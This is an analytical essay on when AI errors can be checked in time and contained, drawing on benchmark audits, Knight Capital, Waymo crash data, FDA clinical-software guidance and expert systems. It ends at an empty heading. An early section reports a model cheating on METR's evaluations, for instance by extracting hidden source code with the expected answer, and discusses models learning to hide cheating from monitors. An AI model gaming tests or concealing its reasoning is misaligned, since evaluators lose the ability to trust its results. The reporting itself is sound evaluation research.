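Outside evaluators of AI can have a similar problem if the developer supplies part of the evidence. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and judged that its software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. METR's own main measurement was inconclusive, so it based this judgment partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR reported that this review had not changed its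 conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

### Pressure on the check

A check can also lose its independence after a builder has measured it. Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes five of every thousand wrong answers a system gives, and all five exploit the same gap in the tests. If the builder then trains the system by rewarding whatever passes, answers that exploit the gap become more common, and the same tests may now pass fifty or five hundred of every thousand wrong answers. Searching through many attempts for one that passes has a similar effect even without training, because it selects attempts that exploit the gap.

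METR's main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was inconclusive because the model often cheated. The measurement estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

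| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure seems most sensible for someone who wants the work done properly, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR could reclassify only the cheating it had detected, so any it missed counts as success in all three estimates. METR also cautioned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

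Training a model until no cheating is visible could make any remaining cheating harder to find. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. It therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. Penalizing suspicious reasoning may produce a model that still cheats but no longer writes about it.

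### When the check itself is wrong

METR could at least tell what many of its tests had missed. For some widely used tests, nobody knew for years how often the tests were wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects, with tests to check whether a model has fixed each one. Three experts reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because an earlier model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent had serious faults. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One problem's tests, for instance, required a function name that the description never mentioned. In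 another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.

These percentages do not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that were hard for models, where faulty tests are more likely. The 138 audited problems included about 82 faulty ones, or about 16 percent of the full 500. The other 362 could contain more.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. The models had seen this material in training, so the tests were no longer independent of them. Memorization can even hide faults in the tests. A model that remembers the required function name will pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail because they had to invent a name.

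OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks more closely, with a researcher making the final judgment, and 200 were classified as broken, or 27.4 percent of the whole set. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

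The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro. If 27 to 34 percent of the tasks were broken, these models must have passed some of the broken ones. This is possible because, although some faulty tests are too strict and reject good work, others check too little and let incomplete work through. The engineers identified too little checking as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the reviewing agents did so in only 4.1 percent. A builder who relied on the agents alone would have underestimated this more dangerous fault.

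The engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis, so its conclusions could not influence them. But they saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could not have found any broken tasks it missed among the other 445.

### Restoring independence

| Remedy | Why it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Different data | The checker has different gaps in its knowledge | Extra records or a second model, which may be less accurate overall |
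| A different method | Different cases are hard for it | Building and maintaining a second way of reaching or testing an answer |
| Held-back tests | Nobody has trained or selected the system to pass them | Experts' time to write them, and new tests as the old ones become known |
| Measurement of the world | The result does not depend on a model's or a reviewer's opinion | Equipment, materials and waiting |
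| Sampled audits by people who have not seen the answer | They cannot defer to the system's answer | Doing the whole job again for each case in the sample |

A less accurate checker can be the better choice if its weaknesses differ from those of the system it checks. Suppose one model catches 95 percent of errors in general but only 40 percent of those made by a closely related system. An unrelated model that catches 80 percent in both cases would find twice as many of that system's errors, although it would rank lower on a general test. Pombal and colleagues found that combining judges from five model families reduced the judges' bias towards their own work but did not remove it, and that including good judges mattered more than including many families.

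Writing the same program again is an unreliable way to get a different method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions used to cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. But another AI agent might well repeat the circle mistake in its version. A check that tried a few smaller circles would expose the mistake and take little work to write. A formal proof checker and DENDRAL's comparison with a laboratory spectrum are similarly independent because neither repeats the search that produced the answer.

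A second version of a program is most useful when someone can act on a disagreement between the two. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. A disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong, but two programs can also agree because they contain the same error.

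A held-back test becomes less independent as a builder reuses it. If a builder tries twenty versions of a system on a secret test and keeps the best, the choice favors versions that happen to suit that test. Publishing the test makes this worse, because its answers may end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI describes private tests written and graded by experts as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

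Sampled audits measure uncaught errors directly, so they can reveal a loss of independence whatever its cause. To avoid automation bias, the auditor should work through the original case before looking at the system's answer. In the opening example, about 1 in 200 accepted answers is wrong if the check is independent, and about 6 in 200 if it misses 60 percent of the system's errors. Auditing 200 accepted answers would usually distinguish these two cases. At an hour per answer, the audit takes one person five weeks, and the builder has to repeat it after any major change to the system or its users' requests.

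Like a test suite, an audit of this size will usually miss very rare errors. For critical aircraft systems, regulators in practice allow no more than about one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at rates this low, and that the other arguments for assuming independence are too weak.

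## How much time must there be to notice and correct an error?

To prevent harm, a check on a single answer must finish before a wrong answer does damage, however independent the check is. An audit that takes five weeks can reveal that such a check has stopped working, but it comes too late for answers that people have already acted on.

### The time inequality

Slack is the time between an answer and the harm it will do if it is wrong. People can prevent that harm only if

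slack > time to notice + time to decide + time to correct

A use that fails this inequality is time-critical.

Suppose a program drafts a letter at 4 p.m. on Monday, and the office will send it at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The slack is 41 hours. A colleague notices a mistake in the draft at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, spends 15 minutes deciding what the letter should say, and rewrites it in 30. The correction is finished 18 hours and 45 minutes after the program wrote the draft, with more than 22 hours to spare.

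Suppose a program monitors a chemical plant, where a fault will burst a pipe two minutes after the sensors register it. The program takes 20 seconds to respond and recommends closing the wrong valve, which leaves the operator 100 seconds to notice and correct the error. The operator needs 40 seconds to see that the gauges contradict the recommendation, 30 to choose the right valve and 45 to close it. That adds up to 115 seconds, so the pipe bursts 15 seconds before the valve is closed.

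The times vary from case to case, so a builder should not rely on averages. If a check would catch 90 percent of errors given enough time, but has enough time in only 60 percent of cases, it catches 54 percent of them. That is too few for the system in the first section's example to be worth having. A test that gives reviewers unlimited time will not reveal this problem.

### Fast answers and short slack

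People may want a fast answer even when a wrong one is easy to undo. A spam filter sorts a message in a fraction of a second, but the recipient can still find the message in the spam folder for weeks. A records program might spend a month working out which files an archive no longer needs, then permanently delete them in a minute. If nobody sees the list before the deletion, the month gives no one a chance to catch an error.

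A faster program can increase the slack when something outside the program sets the deadline. If the plant's program answered in 2 seconds instead of 20, the operator would have 118 seconds and could close the right valve with 3 seconds to spare. But when the program's own actions cause the harm, a faster program can do more damage before anyone notices.

A builder can also allow more time to catch errors by delaying any step that can't be undone. The archive could move the files to a holding area for 30 days, and a bank could hold unusually large payments overnight. This delays correct decisions too, and it helps only if somebody checks for mistakes during the delay.

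### Why real-time work was hard for expert systems

Builders in the 1980s had trouble getting an expert system to produce any useful answer by a deadline. *Intelligent Real-Time Problem Solving* (Erman, 1990) summarizes a November 1989 workshop on this problem, sponsored by the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted systems that could meet deadlines in tasks like avoiding threats in flight and replanning a mission, but its program managers wrote in the preface that real-time AI lagged far behind what these applications needed.

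One difficulty was that data could change while a program was working. A program like MYCIN could treat the facts of a case as fixed, but a program that monitors an aircraft may conclude that a route is safe and then receive a radar report that contradicts this. It has to withdraw that conclusion and any others based on it while more reports arrive. Erman listed adapting to such changes among the abilities existing systems lacked.

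An inference engine working through one goal needs a way to stop when something more urgent happens, and perhaps to return to the first goal later. It also needs to judge which problem is more urgent, and that judgment takes some of the available time.

Builders also found it hard to guarantee a response time. The work an inference engine does depends on how many rules apply and how many further goals they create, so two similar cases can take very different amounts of time. Builders cannot rely on a program to meet a ten-second deadline if it usually answers in one second but sometimes takes thirty. They can have the program produce a rough answer first and improve it while time remains, but the rough answer is more likely to be wrong.

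Faster computers have made many of these deadlines easier to meet, but they have done much less to help the chemical plant operator, who still needs 115 seconds to recover from a wrong recommendation.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, an order router at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, far faster than people could correct it. The router was an ordinary program with no expert system or learned model in it. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

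The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

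When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept trading after the orders were complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million a minute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

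Knight had enough time to prevent all this, but nobody noticed the problem. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", and the market did not open until 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market was open, senior staff saw large positions building up but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the same account also held positions from other sources and the monitoring tool gave delayed, inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

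Knight could have stopped the router before finding the cause, but the SEC found that the firm had no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight also had no automatic stop, and exceeding the account's $2 million limit did not block further orders. Its unwanted positions eventually totaled about $6.65 billion, growing by nearly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the router in about a second. A $200 million limit, which would interfere less with normal trading, would have stopped it in about 80 seconds.

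A limit like this can work where a person would be too slow, because people set it in advance, when they have time to think. It also only has to detect that the positions are too large, without identifying what went wrong.

### Should AI stay out of emergencies?

Avoiding time-critical uses has a drawback. Emergencies often happen at night or far from a specialist, and the people present may be slow or make mistakes. Suppose the staff of a small hospital choose the right treatment in 70 of 100 emergencies, and would choose it in 90 if they followed a program's advice. Nobody has time to check the advice, so this use does not satisfy the inequality. But if the hospital therefore rejects the program, 20 more patients in every 100 get the wrong treatment.

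The objection is sound if those numbers are right. A builder can use the inequality to judge whether anyone can catch the system's errors, but not whether people would make more errors without it. The hospital therefore needs good evidence that the program is right 90 times in 100 in emergencies like its own. This evidence is hard to get because there are few specialists to judge the program's answers, which is also why the program is needed.

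In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and suggested deciding separately how far to automate each part. They were cautious about letting a machine choose actions when mistakes have serious consequences, partly because people who stop making decisions lose track of the situation and become worse at taking over. But they accepted that a machine may have to choose and act when a person has no time to respond. Their example was a nuclear reactor that automatically inserts its control rods when it detects certain serious faults.

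The reactor is an easier case than the hospital. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive but leaves the reactor safe. A hospital treating a stroke may have no equally safe choice. A clot-dissolving drug can save a patient whose stroke comes from a blocked vessel but can kill one whose stroke comes from bleeding, and waiting also does harm.

### The evidence from driverless cars

Driving is a better test of the objection because there is now a lot of data on it. If a car fails to recognize a pedestrian, there may be a second or less to correct the mistake. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs a taxi service with nobody behind the wheel to correct it.

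The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's rider-only driving with a human baseline drawn from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports the results as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. The study is part of Waymo's own research program, so the company was assessing its own product.

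The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has since done its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that federal rules require for automated vehicles and state databases of human crashes. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They also had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*.

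| | Kusano and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million | 50 million, from 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million, through June 2026 |
| Who made the comparison | The operator | An outside institute | The operator |
| Result | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries | 81% fewer injury crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

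The similar results for injury crashes are reassuring, but the comparisons are not fully independent because they all rely on crash reports that Waymo files. The human figures miss crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo cites a federal estimate that these make up about 32 percent of injury crashes, and raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Even without this adjustment, Waymo has roughly three quarters fewer injury crashes.

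The evidence on deaths is much weaker because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles. They would then average fewer than three in 271.3 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have about a 7 percent chance of having none over that distance, so even a record with no fatal crashes would not quite establish that the fleet was safer.

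The results also varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the IIHS researchers found Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's more recent figures for the city are much better. Still, a company that expands to a new city cannot assume the average result will hold there.

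The evidence is strong enough to reject an absolute ban on time-critical uses. On the streets where Waymo operated, replacing human drivers appears to have prevented many injuries, even though nobody could check each decision before the car acted on it.

### What can replace a check in time?

Waymo had several advantages that builders of other time-critical systems may lack. One is a narrow operating domain, meaning that its cars drive only in places and conditions the company has chosen. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas and leaves out freeways. With a narrow domain, testing is more likely to have covered the cases that come up. The system also needs a reliable way to tell when a case is outside the domain. It is easier to tell that a car has reached a city boundary than that a patient's combination of illnesses is too unusual for the system.

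Another is a very large amount of testing. By the earlier formula for test suites, a system with failure rate s has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3 ÷ s random cases without a failure. A builder therefore needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases. A hospital that treats 300 strokes a year would take 100 years to see that many.

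Hospitals can pool their cases, and builders can use old records or simulations, but old records do not show how staff will respond to the system's advice. An updated system may also fail in cases that the old version handled correctly. The 271.3 million miles on Waymo's website are the total since the service began, so the software in today's cars has driven only some of them.

A third advantage is a safe fallback state, which the system can enter when something seems wrong and where waiting does little harm. A car can usually slow down and stop, and Knight could have disconnected its router. People can then look for the cause without a deadline. A safe fallback is not always available, since an aircraft cannot stop in midair and a car that stops on a railroad crossing is in more danger.

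The system also has to enter the fallback state when it is wrong, even when its own calculations show no sign of trouble. A separate, simple trigger is therefore safer than relying on the system's confidence in its answer. Knight's position limit could have been such a trigger, because the router's mistake about which orders were complete would not have affected the limit.

Crash statistics can also show that a system has become dangerous, but only after it has hurt people. Relying on them is easier to defend when each error causes one crash than when one error can spread to thousands of cars at once.

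### Time to review in American medical law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made the opportunity to check an answer part of American law. It exempts some clinical decision support, software that helps professionals make decisions about patients, from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the four conditions for the exemption. The software must meet all of them:

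1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from devices that take measurements for a medical purpose.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
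4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review. The FDA also says in its guidance that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Software that detects sepsis or a stroke and raises an alarm therefore remains a medical device.

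Some of the guidance's examples differ mainly in how much time the professional has:

| Outside the FDA's planned enforcement | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

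Software that fails a condition becomes subject to the FDA's authority over devices, which can include a review before the product goes on sale, but it is not banned. The law relies on professionals when they can check each recommendation and gives the FDA a larger role when they cannot. This is a reasonable answer to the emergency objection because it allows urgent uses but lets the FDA demand more evidence for them.

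Software can also be regulated for reasons other than lack of time. Software that analyzes mammograms, for example, fails the first condition even if a radiologist has a week to examine the images.

The current guidance replaced a September 2022 version, which had also treated time-critical use as a reason to fail the third condition. In *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, McCarty (2022) reported that the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson attacked the agency for adding time-critical decisions to the legal test. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA moved both time-critical use and automation bias to the fourth condition on January 6, 2026. The National Law Review noticed that the new text still mentioned time under the third condition in at least one place, and the FDA removed that wording on January 29.

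The move partly addresses Thompson's complaint. The Act does not mention urgency, but a professional needs time to review the basis for a recommendation. The move's practical effect is probably small. An analysis by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), says that the revision is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation and leaves "time critical" undefined.

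In a larger change, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software still fails the third condition. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify because it also fails the fourth.

At a public meeting in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials said they judge urgency by whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation. They said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that a warning about harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth condition. This test is close to the time inequality, although the FDA gives no number of minutes or hours.

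Without a numerical cutoff for what counts as time-critical, some cases are hard to predict. The FDA counts software as time-critical if it uses daily measurements to predict a hospital stay for heart failure, even though a doctor might have days to respond. But its examples of exempt software include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests intravenous fluids, provided the doctor can review the basis for the suggestion. The agency also gives no specific advice on what usability testing would show that professionals can review a recommendation. A manufacturer could start by timing professionals on realistic cases, including some with wrong recommendations, during a normal shift. If most need eight minutes to find the mistake and the patient needs treatment within five, the software is time-critical even if it is labeled otherwise.

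## Can an error be kept within one part of the problem?

The fourth criterion, loose coupling, favors problems in which an error in one part changes little in the others. A Waymo car's misjudgment of a gap in traffic usually affects one street, but when Knight's router failed to track which orders were complete, the error spread into about 4 million trades.

Dividing a problem into parts lets people or programs solve them one at a time, but it does not always keep a mistake in one part from spoiling the others. Long division can be split into steps, for example, but one wrong digit spoils every digit after it. On a page of twenty unrelated sums, a mistake in one leaves the other nineteen unaffected. The lists of the 1980s favored divisible problems, but a builder who expects wrong answers also needs a problem whose other parts remain usable when one is wrong.

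### Simon's watchmakers and Perrow's accidents

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the value of dividing work into stages with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers telephone often, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he takes a call. If there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus finishes about one in 23,000 of the watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine in ten of the units he starts.

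Hora's method protects finished work from interruptions, but it does not keep an error within one unit. If he seals a bent gear inside a unit, the whole watch will run badly.

Simon's related idea of near-decomposability is more relevant to containment. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts affect one another much less than the pieces within each part affect one another. According to *The Architecture of Complexity*, Psych Safety's summary of Simon's essay, each part behaves almost independently in the short run. Simon's example was heat in a building. The air within a room soon reaches an even temperature, but heat leaks slowly through the walls, so the rooms take much longer to reach the same temperature as one another.

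Errors can spread in the same way. A mistake in one warehouse's stock records may affect nobody else this week, but it will affect next month's order when the purchasing department uses the figures. Weak connections between parts often delay an error without stopping it. People can use the delay to correct the mistake, but only if somebody is looking for it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He distinguished coupling from what he called interactive complexity. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack between the parts, so trouble in one quickly reaches the next. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Perrow's examples included these:

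| | Mostly expected interactions | Many unexpected interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly-line manufacturing | A university |
| **Tight coupling** | A dam | A nuclear power plant |

Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and interactively complex. Tight coupling leaves little time to stop an error, and interactive complexity makes it hard to predict where the error will spread. A tightly coupled task can still be manageable if its errors follow a known path, because the builder can put checks along it.

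### Why R1 seldom had to back up

R1, the program that configured DEC's computers, is a good example of a divisible problem. Stefik and colleagues list the six subtasks it carried out, always in this order:

1. Look for serious faults in the customer's order, such as mismatched items.
2. Put components in the cabinets that hold the central processor.
3. Put boxes in the expansion cabinets, and components in the boxes.
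4. Put panels in the expansion cabinets.
5. Lay out the system on the floor.
6. Work out the cables.

A program that solves a problem by trial and error often has to backtrack, or undo earlier decisions that did not lead to a solution. The program R1 almost never backtracked. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, explains that a program can work this way if it can tell at each step whether an action is consistent with an acceptable result, and if its decisions can be ordered so that each one affects only later parts of the solution.

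Tape drives show why the sequence of R1's steps mattered. One master drive could control up to seven others, and if a customer's order had too many drives for its masters, R1 added a part that turned one of the drives into a master. It had to do this before connecting the masters to the computer, because the number of masters helped determine how many adaptors the order needed. The number of adaptors in turn helped determine whether the customer needed another cabinet. If R1 had started with the cabinets, it might have had to change them later.

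McDermott learned this order from DEC's specialists. They found it strange to be asked how much they knew about the constraints, but could reliably describe the subtasks and their order. He extracted 480 rules from them, 96 for determining when to start a subtask and 384 for determining how to extend a partly finished configuration.

R1 needed a different method for one subtask, which was placing circuit modules in slots, preferably in a sequence based on their priority and speed. If the next module in the sequence needed more space than was left, or a different type of slot, R1 had to decide whether to leave slots empty or place a later module out of turn. Stefik and colleagues compare this to packing objects into bins, a problem they knew no way to solve without search.

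If the modules did not fit in an acceptable sequence, R1 could also add another box to the order, and a cabinet to hold it if necessary. Many designers lack this option. The customer paid more, but R1 could continue without undoing earlier work.

R1's method did little to stop an error from spreading within an order. If the program counted the adaptors wrongly, it could then choose the wrong cabinets, draw the wrong floor plan and specify the wrong cables. Errors stayed within a single order because, in this business, one customer's faulty order did not change another's.

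### When the parts interact

Many problems have no such order. Stefik and colleagues write that a designer must divide a large system into subproblems, which are seldom independent. The designer often cannot tell from part of a design whether it belongs to any complete solution. For example, a bridge support may look excellent by itself but be in the wrong place for the road, and planners have the same difficulty judging part of a plan.

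A small example comes from NOAH, a program that planned a robot's actions. The robot had to paint a ceiling and a ladder. The plan for each goal works by itself, but if the robot paints the ladder first, it cannot climb the wet ladder to reach the ceiling. NOAH avoided this by leaving the order open until it had worked out both plans. It then found the conflict and put the ceiling first.

Stefik and colleagues call this approach least commitment, because the program delays each decision until there is a reason to make it. MOLGEN, which designed genetics experiments, used it on a larger scale. When a choice in one part of an experiment limited the choices in another, MOLGEN recorded the limit as a constraint and passed it to the other part. Sometimes several options remained and no constraint favored any of them, so MOLGEN had to guess, and a bad guess could cause conflicts elsewhere in the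 design.

EL, a program that analyzed electrical circuits, had to make assumptions, such as whether a transistor was switched on, and it recorded which conclusions depended on each one. If an assumption led to a contradiction, EL could withdraw it and the conclusions that depended on it, and keep the rest. It also recorded the contradictory combination of assumptions to avoid trying it again.

Records like EL's make errors easier to repair because people can see how far an error has spread, though they do not make the problem loosely coupled. An organization using an AI system could similarly record which decisions relied on each of the system's answers. But the records help only after somebody has noticed the error, and EL could recognize contradictions only among the facts it represented.

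### Twenty steps in a row

Containing errors within each step can make a long task much more likely to succeed. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step depends on the one before, and the system gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If a check after each step catches and repairs 90 percent of the errors, each step is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to 0.995²⁰, or about 90 percent.

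The result also depends on what one error does to the rest:

| | No check | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 20 results are right | 36% | 90% |
| Average number of right results, if an error spoils every later step | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Average number of right results, if an error stays in its own step | 19.0 | 19.9 |

If each error stays within one step, a task that nobody checks yields as many right results, on average, as a task in which errors spread but people check every step. Containing errors helps only if people can use 19 right results when the twentieth is wrong. Nineteen correct letters to customers are nearly as useful as 20, but one wrong step out of 20 in a drug calculation may produce a lethal dose.

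Checking early also saves work. If a perfect check is available only at the end, and the system starts again whenever the result is wrong, it will need an average of 2.8 attempts, or about 56 steps. With a perfect check after each step, it will need only about 21 steps. Hora has the same advantage over Tempus, although their work is interrupted by telephone calls rather than errors.

The figure of 90 percent is based on the assumptions that the check works as well on this system's errors as on others and that every repair is correct. If the check shares the system's weaknesses and misses 60 percent of its errors, the chance that all 20 steps are right drops to about 54 percent. If the check catches 90 percent of errors but a fifth of the repairs are wrong, the chance is about 75 percent.

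Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a tenth of all tasks are hard, and the system gets half the steps wrong in those but makes no errors in the rest. It still gets 95 percent of steps right overall. Without any check, it completes about 90 percent of tasks correctly instead of 36 percent, but it almost never completes a hard one correctly. A builder who sees only the average could assume that errors are equally likely in every task and use the system on the hard ones.

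Keeping an error within one part of the problem requires a way to check individual steps. R1 could judge each extension of a configuration as it went. Design and planning problems often do not allow such checks, because nobody can recognize a wrong fragment until more of the solution is in place.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested how long a task a language model could complete with small steps and frequent checks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, language models had usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20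 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves.

Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate agent, which was a new request to the model GPT-4.1 mini. The agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It had to return the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next agent. MAKER asked for several answers to each step and accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

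MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. To see why voting made this possible, suppose each answer is right with probability p and there is only one tempting wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a system that accepts the first answer has almost no chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9 percent. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task, so a puzzle twice as long takes only a little more than twice as much computation.

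The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they were not quite independent in practice. A few steps were much harder for the model than the others, for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes on a step were also both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced these correlated errors. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive.

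Voting can also make errors on a hard step more likely. If a model answers a step correctly only 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy on that step to about 23 percent. If every step in a chain must be right, one step like this will usually make the final result wrong.

The puzzle is tightly coupled, since one wrong move can derail everything after it. MAKER left that coupling in place but caught errors at each step before they could spread. This was possible because the puzzle has few of the unexpected interactions Perrow described. The position of the disks contains all the information the next agent needs, and an error can affect the rest of the task only through that position.

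Ordinary work seldom has these advantages. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the problem into steps. Every step had one right answer, so MAKER could count identical votes. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before running a million steps. If a manager asked for a plan to reorganize a hospital, nobody could say beforehand what the steps should be, and two good answers to the same step would rarely match word for word.

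Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to test whether models can follow clear instructions through a long task. They also built a version that divides a problem into steps on its own, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into steps this small. Their experiment is good evidence that checking each step works for long procedures people already understand, such as applying a fixed set of rules to a large archive, but weak evidence about work whose steps nobody knows in advance.

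### What happens when agents share ordinary work

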